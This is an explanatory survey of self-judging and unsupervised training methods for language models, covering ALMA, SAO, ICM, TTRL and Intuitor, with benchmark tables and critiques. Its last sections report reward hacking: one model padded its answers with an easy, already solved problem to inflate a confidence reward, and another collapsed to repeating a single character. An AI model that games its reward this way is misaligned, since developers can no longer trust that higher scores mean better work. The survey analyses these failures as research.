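ALMA's judge also uses probabilities, but on a scale from 0 to 10. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 9 and 40% to a score of 10, the answer receives 9.4. Yasunaga and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to judge using 4,000 human scores. It reached 66.9% on RewardBench when it gave whole-number scores. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, raised this to 84.6%, and further training on 20,000 of the model's own verdicts raised it to 86.3%.

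ALMA first trains the base model on 5,000 seed answers, then runs ten rounds of self-judging. In each round, the model writes 200 answers to each of 50,000 prompts, and ALMA keeps the best answer to each prompt. It then retrains the base model from the beginning on everything collected so far. Some of the answers come from earlier versions of the model, because using only the latest version led to more invented facts. The ten rounds produce about 100 million answers, and the whole process took about five days on 512 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs.

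The finished model scored 22.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, almost the same as Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct at 22.9%. These are length-controlled win rates, which are statistically adjusted to remove the judge's bias toward long answers. Most of the improvement over the base model came from training on the seed answers. On five sets of prompts, with answers scored out of 10 by GPT-4o, the base model averaged 4.00, the model trained on the seed answers 7.94, the finished model 8.22 and Meta's assistant 8.25. The ten rounds added only 0.28 points. They added twice as much on ArmoRM, an open reward model, but the team had also used ArmoRM to choose its settings, so ALMA may be partly tuned to score well on it.

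Finer scores don't help if the model can't tell whether an answer is right. Self-Rewarding produced its smallest gains in mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this weakness by having the model judge a solution step by step. It also describes an earlier method, meta-rewarding, in which the model judges its own judgments.

### SAO, step by step

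Both methods above need human examples to teach the model to judge. SAO skips this stage by starting with an assistant that can already judge. Yin and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

1. The model reads a short description of a person and guesses a request that this person might make. For a newly hired general counsel at a company called TurpCo Industries, it wrote a request for a detailed report on the company's legal risks. Each persona yields one prompt.
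2. The model writes two answers to the prompt.
3. It reads both answers and ranks them as "an impartial judge", using the four criteria of relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. The paper describes one comparison per pair, without the repeat in reversed order that SALMON used to cancel out position bias.
4. The team trains the model on 60,000 of these pairs in a single pass, using four A100 GPUs.

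The last step uses SimPO, a relative of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model. Its reward is simply the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, multiplied by a constant $\beta$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Each token adds a negative term to the total log-probability, so without the division a long answer would normally have a lower reward than a short one. The loss also includes a margin $\gamma$, by which the better answer's reward should exceed the worse one's:

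$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\right]$$

Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 3. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.50 per token for the better answer and −0.60 for the worse one. The rewards are −5 and −6, so the better answer leads by 1. That is 2 short of the margin $\gamma$, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(-2)$, or about 2.13. The better answer already has the higher reward, but the loss still pushes the model to widen the lead. If training moves the averages to −0.40 and −0.80, the lead grows to 4, which is 1 more than the margin, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

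| | Gemma-2-9B-it | With SAO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With SAO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (GPT-4-Turbo as judge) | 51.1% | 69.2% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, plain (GPT-4-Turbo) | 38.1% | 66.0% | 22.6% | 39.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (Qwen2-72B) | 56.5% | 76.0% | 29.4% | 42.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, plain (Qwen2-72B) | 39.3% | 71.6% | 29.2% | 49.1% |
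| Arena-Hard, 500 difficult requests (GPT-4) | 40.8% | 54.3% | 20.6% | 28.1% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 (GPT-4) | 8.41 | 8.66 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Average of six benchmarks with fixed answers | 74.28 | 74.41 | 68.19 | 68.20 |

Yin and colleagues write some of these gains with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Gemma's length-controlled win rate rose by 18.1 points, a relative increase of about 35%.

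Gemma, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored 69.2% after SAO, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. Few people would conclude from this that Gemma is the better assistant overall. Its scores on benchmarks with fixed answers hardly changed, so SAO seems to have affected how the model presents information far more than the knowledge it has. Gemma lost two points on one of these benchmarks, a set of school maths problems, but gained three on Math500, another maths benchmark.

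Keeping these scores steady still matters, because training on outside data can lower them. After SimPO training on UltraFeedback, an outside dataset with existing labels, Gemma reached a slightly higher length-controlled win rate (72.4%), but its average on the fixed-answer benchmarks fell to 70.38. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers fit its existing abilities better than outside data does.

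In their example of an improved answer, the trained model is asked for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway, and it names about three times as many people as the original model. The list wrongly includes Tom Hanks, who was a film star for decades before his Broadway debut in 2013. The original answer also has errors, but the longer list gives a judge more names to check, and the judges reward completeness, which is one of the four criteria.

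A small amount of data produces most of the effect. With 10,000 pairs, Gemma's plain win rate reached 74.06% with Qwen2-72B as the judge, and it stayed around 72% with more pairs. Yin and colleagues conclude that performance saturates at 10,000 pairs, but their length-controlled win rate rose from 70.3% at that size to 76.0% at 60,000.

The training method made a large difference. On the same self-generated pairs, DPO reached a plain win rate of 49.81%, compared with 74.04% for SimPO.

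### What SAO still depends on

SAO relies on its starting models' ability to judge, which comes at least partly from earlier training on human feedback. Among smaller assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it gained eight points in length-controlled win rate with SAO, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 21.9% to 20.1%. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the model clearly didn't improve. Yin and colleagues suspect that weaker models lack the judgement the method needs. If so, SAO would be least useful to people who can only run very small models.

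The personas come from Persona Hub, a collection that other researchers built automatically from web data. The team also tried asking Gemma for prompts without personas. Nearly half of the 10,000 results were repeats, and 744 were requests to summarise *Pride and Prejudice* in four slightly different wordings. Training on these prompts still raised the plain win rate from 39.3% to 62.5%, so the method works without the outside collection, although using personas raised the rate considerably further, to 72.3%.

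GPT-4 and other outside models graded the finished models on the chat benchmarks, with no human graders. The paper, including its appendix, reports no test of refusals or misuse. Its impact statement warns about inaccurate and invented content but doesn't discuss harmful requests. The experiments therefore don't show whether SAO weakens, preserves or strengthens the original assistants' safety training.

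### How much of the gain is length

Judges tend to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing of substance, according to the review of earlier work in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A self-judging model with this bias will mark its longer answers as better and learn to write more of them. SimPO stops length from distorting the reward, but it can't correct a verdict that favoured an answer for its length.

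Some of SAO's most striking results change after correction for length. Yin and colleagues also trained Gemma on pairs of answers that different models had written and judged, to find out whether the answers or the verdicts matter more. Each training run used 10,000 prompts, and Qwen2-72B graded the results on AlpacaEval. In the table below, "Llama" is Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Answers from | Verdicts from | Plain win rate | Length-controlled |
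| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Gemma | – | 39.30% | 56.50% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.06% | 70.28% |
| Llama | Gemma | 72.73% | 67.30% |
| Gemma | Llama | 34.35% | 58.39% |
| Llama | Llama | 34.41% | 59.32% |
| Gemma | GPT-4o | 52.80% | 63.37% |
| Gemma | GPT-4o-mini | 68.51% | 71.54% |

Gemma's plain win rate rose 35 points with its own verdicts and fell five points with Llama's. Which model had written the answers made little difference. Yin and colleagues conclude that judging is the critical factor, and that Gemma is a better judge for this purpose than GPT-4o.

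The length-controlled column supports the first conclusion but weakens the second. The gap between Gemma's verdicts and Llama's shrinks from 40 points to 12, so much of it probably comes from Gemma choosing longer answers. By this measure, Llama's verdicts slightly improve the model instead of harming it. Gemma's verdicts still give better results than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o-mini's give slightly better results than either.

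Yin and colleagues also tested two simple rules for choosing the better answer. Choosing at random lowered the plain win rate to 8.82%, and always choosing the shorter answer lowered it to 3.29%. Both are far below the untrained model's rate, so bad verdicts make the model much worse. Always choosing the longer answer would have been the most informative test, but they report no result for it. If that rule had produced a win rate close to 74%, much of Gemma's apparent judgement would have been a preference for length.

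A second round of self-training supports the same conclusion. It raised the plain win rate from 74.06% to 86.46%, but the length-controlled rate only from 70.28% to 74.13%. The length correction raised Gemma's score by 17 points before any training and lowered it by 12 after two rounds, which suggests that the model's answers went from shorter than the reference answers to longer.

Length explains only part of the gain. With the full 60,000 pairs, Gemma's length-controlled rate rose by 18 to 20 points, depending on the judge. In a comparison with three other judges, the length-controlled gain was smaller: 4.1 points with Llama 3.3 70B, 6.1 with Llama 3.1 70B and 10.6 with Qwen2.5-72B. The plain rate rose by 27 to 33 points with each of them. These results suggest a real improvement of perhaps 5 to 20 points, depending on the judge.

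### Self-preference

Judges may also favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be better. Yang and colleagues therefore compared only answers of about equal quality. They had GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

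The team counted how often each model chose its own answer from such a pair. They then subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not include the model's own answers, to account for general style preferences and the order of the answers. Beforehand, they checked that each model could recognise a much better answer, since a judge that chooses at random would also appear unbiased.

More capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and were often more biased. Some recognised quality well but still favoured their own work. Asking the judge to compare answers on one criterion at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A self-judging method could easily adopt this by changing its prompt, but about two-thirds of the bias remains.

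The measurements depend on which answers two closed models score as equal in quality, and the two models' scores correlate only moderately (0.66). When three human experts sorted 1,000 closely matched answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic classification of pairs about 80% of the time. Another study, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), focuses on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. It examines whether changing the style of the answers and a model's training data can reduce the bias.

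Self-preference probably affects self-judging less than its name suggests. In Self-Rewarding and SAO, the model compares two answers it wrote itself, so a bias towards its own work over another model's doesn't favour either answer. The model could still favour the answer more typical of its style. But in SAO's experiments, Gemma's verdicts on Llama's answers worked almost as well as its verdicts on its own answers, so familiarity with its own writing can't be the main source of the gain.

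The bias can also affect the final evaluation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. If the judge preferred answers from its own model family, Gemma and Llama would score lower both before and after training, so the bias wouldn't produce an improvement by itself. But it could if training made their answers more like GPT-4's.

### When good and bad answers become too similar

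Repeating the loop causes a different problem. As a model improves, its worst answers improve too, so the two answers in a preference pair become harder to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o-mini scored both answers in each pair, and the average gap between the scores shrank ninefold.

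The formula for a DPO update shows why this matters. An update changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \big(1 - \sigma(\hat{r})\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The term $\hat{r}$ is the difference in reward between the two answers, and $1 - \sigma(\hat{r})$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The last bracket sets the direction. Its first part makes the better answer more likely and its second part makes the worse one less likely. If the answers are nearly the same, the two parts almost cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most

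$$C \cdot \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers. As these become more alike, the update shrinks towards zero. The factor $C$ varies from pair to pair, so this only follows if $C$ doesn't grow as the distance shrinks.

The ordinary self-rewarding model's progress slowed but didn't stop, so the paper overstates the result when it describes it as a collapse of training. The model's plain win rate kept rising over the four rounds, from 11.0 to 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, it peaked in the third round and then dipped slightly.

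Their remedy takes the preferred and rejected answers from different stages of training. In the first half of each round, the current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt. The current model scores them all, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. It usually comes from the original model, which keeps the quality of rejected answers low. In the second half, the team trains a temporary model on these pairs. If the temporary model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it replaces that answer as the preferred one. The team then trains the current model on the improved pairs. Each round takes about twice as much work as an ordinary round, so they compared two rounds of their method with four of the ordinary one.

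| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled: ordinary | Length-controlled: new method | Plain: ordinary | Plain: new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.37% | 3.41% | 3.42% | 8.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.92% | 27.94% | 19.69% | 29.44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.57% | 38.70% | 32.91% | 33.66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.53% | 34.01% | 18.14% | 35.90% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.48% | 30.58% | 27.58% | 35.16% |

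The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved clearly on both measures. The smallest model's gain disappears after correction for length, and the largest model's is only three points. Most of the effect comes from using the original model's answers as the rejected ones. With this technique alone, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled rate of 25.73% after four rounds. ALMA has a similar safeguard, but it uses answers from earlier versions of the model as good examples and has no rejected answers.

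Preparing this experiment also involved closed models. The judging examples came from UltraFeedback. The team had GPT-4o score 2,000 of them and kept the 1,871 for which its ranking matched the existing ratings. Those ratings come from GPT-4, although the paper calls them human.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own verdicts with those of AutoJ, a separate judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better results. This seems to conflict with SAO, where Gemma's own verdicts led to a higher plain win rate than those of ArmoRM or GPT-4o. The difference most likely comes from the starting models. Gemma-2-9B-it had already been through Google's full assistant training, whereas the Llama model in this experiment was a base model that had learned to judge from fewer than 2,000 examples.

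## Experiments that train on what the model finds consistent

In the self-judging methods, the model scores one answer or compares two, and makes each judgment separately. Another group of methods relies on agreement across many outputs. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that are consistent with one another across a whole dataset. Other methods reward the answers a model gives most often or with the most confidence. None of these methods needs an answer key for training. They all assume that what the model finds coherent tends to be true, which holds on some tasks and fails badly on others.

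### How ICM chooses labels

ICM starts with a base model and a set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Each claim needs the label True or False. The first part of ICM's score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

$$P(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labelled dataset, $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. For each claim, ICM puts the other labelled claims in the prompt as examples and measures the probability the model assigns to $y_i$. The total is high when the labels follow one pattern the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness.

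Labelling every claim True is also a pattern, and a very predictable one. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

$$I(D) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

The function $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The rules are simple. A can't be better than B while B is better than A, and two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The full score combines the two parts:

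$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and the team sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

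Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. There are 16 ways to label these claims. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four. The table below shows three of those four and one labeling that breaks the rules, with invented probabilities to show how the score works.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Assumed probability of each label | $\alpha P$ | $I$ | $U$ |
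| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −322 | 0 | −322 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The first row matches the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second reverses every label, which is also a single pattern, but it scores lower because the model has already learned roughly what the word means. The third mixes the two, so each label is hard to predict from the others.

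With these numbers, the last row has the best score even though it contains two contradictions. Each contradiction adds 2 to $I$ because the sum covers every pair in both orders, but this penalty is small next to a weight of 50. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly during its search as well.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a dataset with thousands of claims, so ICM builds the set step by step:

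1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, preferably an unlabelled one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label. It can also return to a labelled claim, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model considers more probable, given all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, ICM tries every allowed combination for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest $U$.
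5. It keeps any change that raises $U$. It keeps a change that lowers $U$ with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the score.

The temperature $T$ falls as the step number $n$ rises:

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \log n}\right)$$

At step 1, $T$ is 10, so ICM accepts a change that lowers $U$ by 1 with a probability of about 0.90. At step 1,000, $T$ is about 1.28 and the probability is 0.46. For a change that lowers $U$ by 10, the probability drops from 0.37 to less than 0.001. Accepting worse labels early helps the search escape a set of labels that fit together but are wrong. This technique, simulated annealing, is common in problems with too many combinations to check. ICM needed two to four steps per claim on average.

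### How ICM compares with human labels

Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train or prompt Llama models, then tested the models on new claims from four tasks. In Alpaca, the model decides which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. In TruthfulQA, it checks answers to questions about common misconceptions, and in GSM8K, it checks solutions to school maths problems. In the fourth task, it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote.

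| Accuracy with labels from | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Author's gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICM | 68.0% | 90.9% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| People (Alpaca) or the answer key (the rest) | 65.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 81.9% | 75.1% | 77.0% |

ICM came within about a point of the answer key on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth, Alpaca. But each human training label for Alpaca came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM therefore did better than single, noisy judgments, which is much easier than beating careful human labelling.

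Labels as accurate as ICM's but with randomly placed errors gave worse results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are easier to learn from because they match the model's own understanding of the task.

The gender task tests whether ICM can elicit an ability that people lack. Five annotators reached 60% accuracy, while ICM reached about 80%. The result also suggests a privacy risk, because the model infers a personal trait from ordinary writing.

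Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Production conversations are too long for hundreds of them to fit in one prompt, so the team used a variant of the search that splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, relabels the remaining part with that model, and repeats. They trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labeled this way and a second on production-quality human labels. They then trained one assistant with each reward model, using 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

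A proprietary reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The proprietary judge was itself probably trained on human labels, so there is no obvious reason it would favour the ICM assistant. But its safety score measures how highly it rates the assistant's answers, not how the assistant behaves when someone tries to misuse it. The two reward models were less evenly matched than the assistants. On RewardBench, the human-trained one was more accurate on average than ICM's, which scored 79%. On two difficult parts of the benchmark it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

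ICM can't find a preference that the model has no way to guess. To show this, the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which used the word "sun", and asked which was better. ICM did no better than chance. Likewise, ICM can find the values of a particular group of people only if the model already recognises them. For alignment, Wen and colleagues suggest that people set the principles and do the checking, and that ICM label which response follows each principle better.

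### What produces ICM's results

Wen and colleagues thought their own results looked too good to be true, so they removed the labels from their data files and ran the method again. One author also repeated the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had less success when they ran the published code with the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. A developer with no correct labels can't see such a peak and so can't stop there. The team includes Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the ICM paper, so the criticism comes partly from within the original group.

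Shrivastava and colleagues then tested simpler methods to find out which parts of ICM matter. They first prompted the model with a few randomly labelled examples, which closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Even wrongly labelled examples show the model what kind of task it is and which words to answer with.

The paper's best simple method combines two parts of ICM. It uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, which the paper calls bootstrapping, and removes contradictions between rounds. It recovered 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting alone and 91 to 99% with training. The method doesn't calculate mutual predictability but still benefits from it indirectly, because each new label depends on the existing ones. Skipping that calculation also saves a lot of computation. ICM has to recheck the labelled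 examples at every step, so the computation it needs grows with the square of their number. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took ICM hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

They also found that the prompts in the original tests ended with an unnecessary space, which probably lowered the untrained models' scores and made ICM's improvement look larger. On the gender task, for instance, the untrained model scored about 75% in their tests, compared with about 65% in the original paper.

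The problem with TruthfulQA is more serious because its consistency rule uses the answer key. The rule requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if they are both true or both false. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, ICM must label them all True or all False, so if it labels one correctly, it gets the others right too. The 90.9% score is therefore not evidence of what ICM can do without labels.

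The near-match with training on correct labels depends on using little data. With about 30,000 training examples for GSM8K and Alpaca instead of about 2,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by another 10 points or so. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small training set mostly brings out what the model already knows, while a large one also teaches it something new.

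### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

The original benchmarks are unusually easy for these methods because truth is the most noticeable difference between the claims, the training data contains similar numbers of true and false claims, and every claim has a right answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which needs less compute, so they didn't test ICM itself.

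They also tested probes, which read the model's internal activations instead of its answers and try to find a direction in them that separates true claims from false ones. Two methods do this without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives confident and opposite scores to a claim and its negation, while principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which such pairs differ most.

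The model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. An added sentence in the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy as a result. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of grammatical tense. The professor's opinion probably lowers accuracy more because it is a stronger pattern to the model.

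A similar problem occurred with real text, even though the prompts clearly stated which property to look for. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked general toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. A developer who asks for labels about honesty could therefore get labels about tone or politics.

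**Unbalanced data.** A developer who wants to detect malicious behaviour usually has many safe examples and few malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. In maths, CCS and PCA did much worse than usual after training only on correct solutions, but about as well or better after training only on incorrect ones.

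**Questions without a right answer.** The third dataset mixes maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the maths claims very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. The team measured this as follows:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

Here $G$ is the set of scores for the maths claims and $X$ is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The result approaches 100% when the opinions all get middling scores, and it is 50% when the two sets of scores look the same. Every method without access to the correct labels stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). According to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping eventually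 marked all politically liberal answers as correct. A model trained on these labels would learn to state one side's opinions as facts.

The researchers tried two remedies, but neither worked on all three challenges. The first was to add labels from a much easier task, such as whether one number is larger than another. A probe trained only on that task reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the malicious commands with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The second was to combine many probes, hoping that some would track the truth. Combined PCA probes followed factual accuracy on the political statements, but they didn't solve the problem with online comments.

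These failures would be hard to notice in real use, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they lack the reliable labels they would need to test the result.

### Rewarding the most common answer

ICM labels claims. In reasoning tasks, a model has to write a whole solution, and the usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the answer key with a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works like this:

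1. The model answers a problem 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the provisional label.
3. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches this label and 0 if it doesn't. The team used 32 of the 64 attempts for training.
4. An algorithm called GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The table gives average accuracy on a single attempt, before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

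| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

A model trained on its own majority-vote answers can surpass the original model's majority-vote score, because the labels come from the current model and improve as it does. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its original majority score. On MATH-500, training the 7B model this way worked nearly as well as training it directly on the correct answers.

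The method improved AIME scores even though the vote was right on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the correct answer is 7 and ten attempts give 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The vote picks 3, so the two attempts that answered 3 are wrongly rewarded. The other eight are also wrong and correctly get 0, so eight of the ten rewards are right. On AIME, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that 92% of rewards were right at the start.

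The 92% makes this explanation look stronger than it is. GRPO compares attempts with each other, so in this example each answer of 3 gets an $A_i$ of +2 and every other answer gets −0.5, which still pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Most of the useful learning on AIME must come from problems where the vote is right, or from habits that carry over from one problem to another.

Several later papers examine what happens when the vote is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in every round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool before counting them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Its safeguard monitors two signs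 for each problem: the share of attempts that agree with the leading answer and how often that answer has recently changed. It intervenes in training accordingly, although high agreement can't show whether the answer is right.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that majority voting discards all the information in the minority answers, which may include the correct one on hard problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when these labels can be trusted.

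Zuo and colleagues' own results showed that the method depends on what the model knows. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Training also failed when settings such as the sampling temperature were unsuitable.

### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded confidence instead of agreement. Their method, Intuitor, needs no final answer to compare, so it can also train on open-ended problems. It measures confidence as self-certainty:

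$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the answer and $|o|$ is its length in tokens. $U$ is now a uniform distribution, in which every possible next token is equally likely. The KL divergence measures how far the model's prediction is from $U$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a divergence of about 0.05, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO favours the answers with above-average self-certainty.

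The table compares this reward with two others, each used to train Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 maths problems. LiveCodeBench tests writing code, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting what code will output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
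| Confidence (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor did slightly worse in maths than training with the answer key, but much better in code, which it hadn't trained on. However, its advantage on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench vanished when the team removed the penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the two methods scored nearly the same with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

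Some of the gain comes from learning to answer in the expected form. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%. A reward for confidence contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of this ability.

A model can also easily exploit a reward for confidence. When a fixed copy of the original model measured confidence, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to raise its reward by adding an easy, already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current model prevented this in the team's tests. A related reward, for low entropy (less uncertainty about the next token), led Qwen2.5-1.5B to repeat a single character whatever the prompt. Intuitor's original settings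 also failed on the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. The team had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers.

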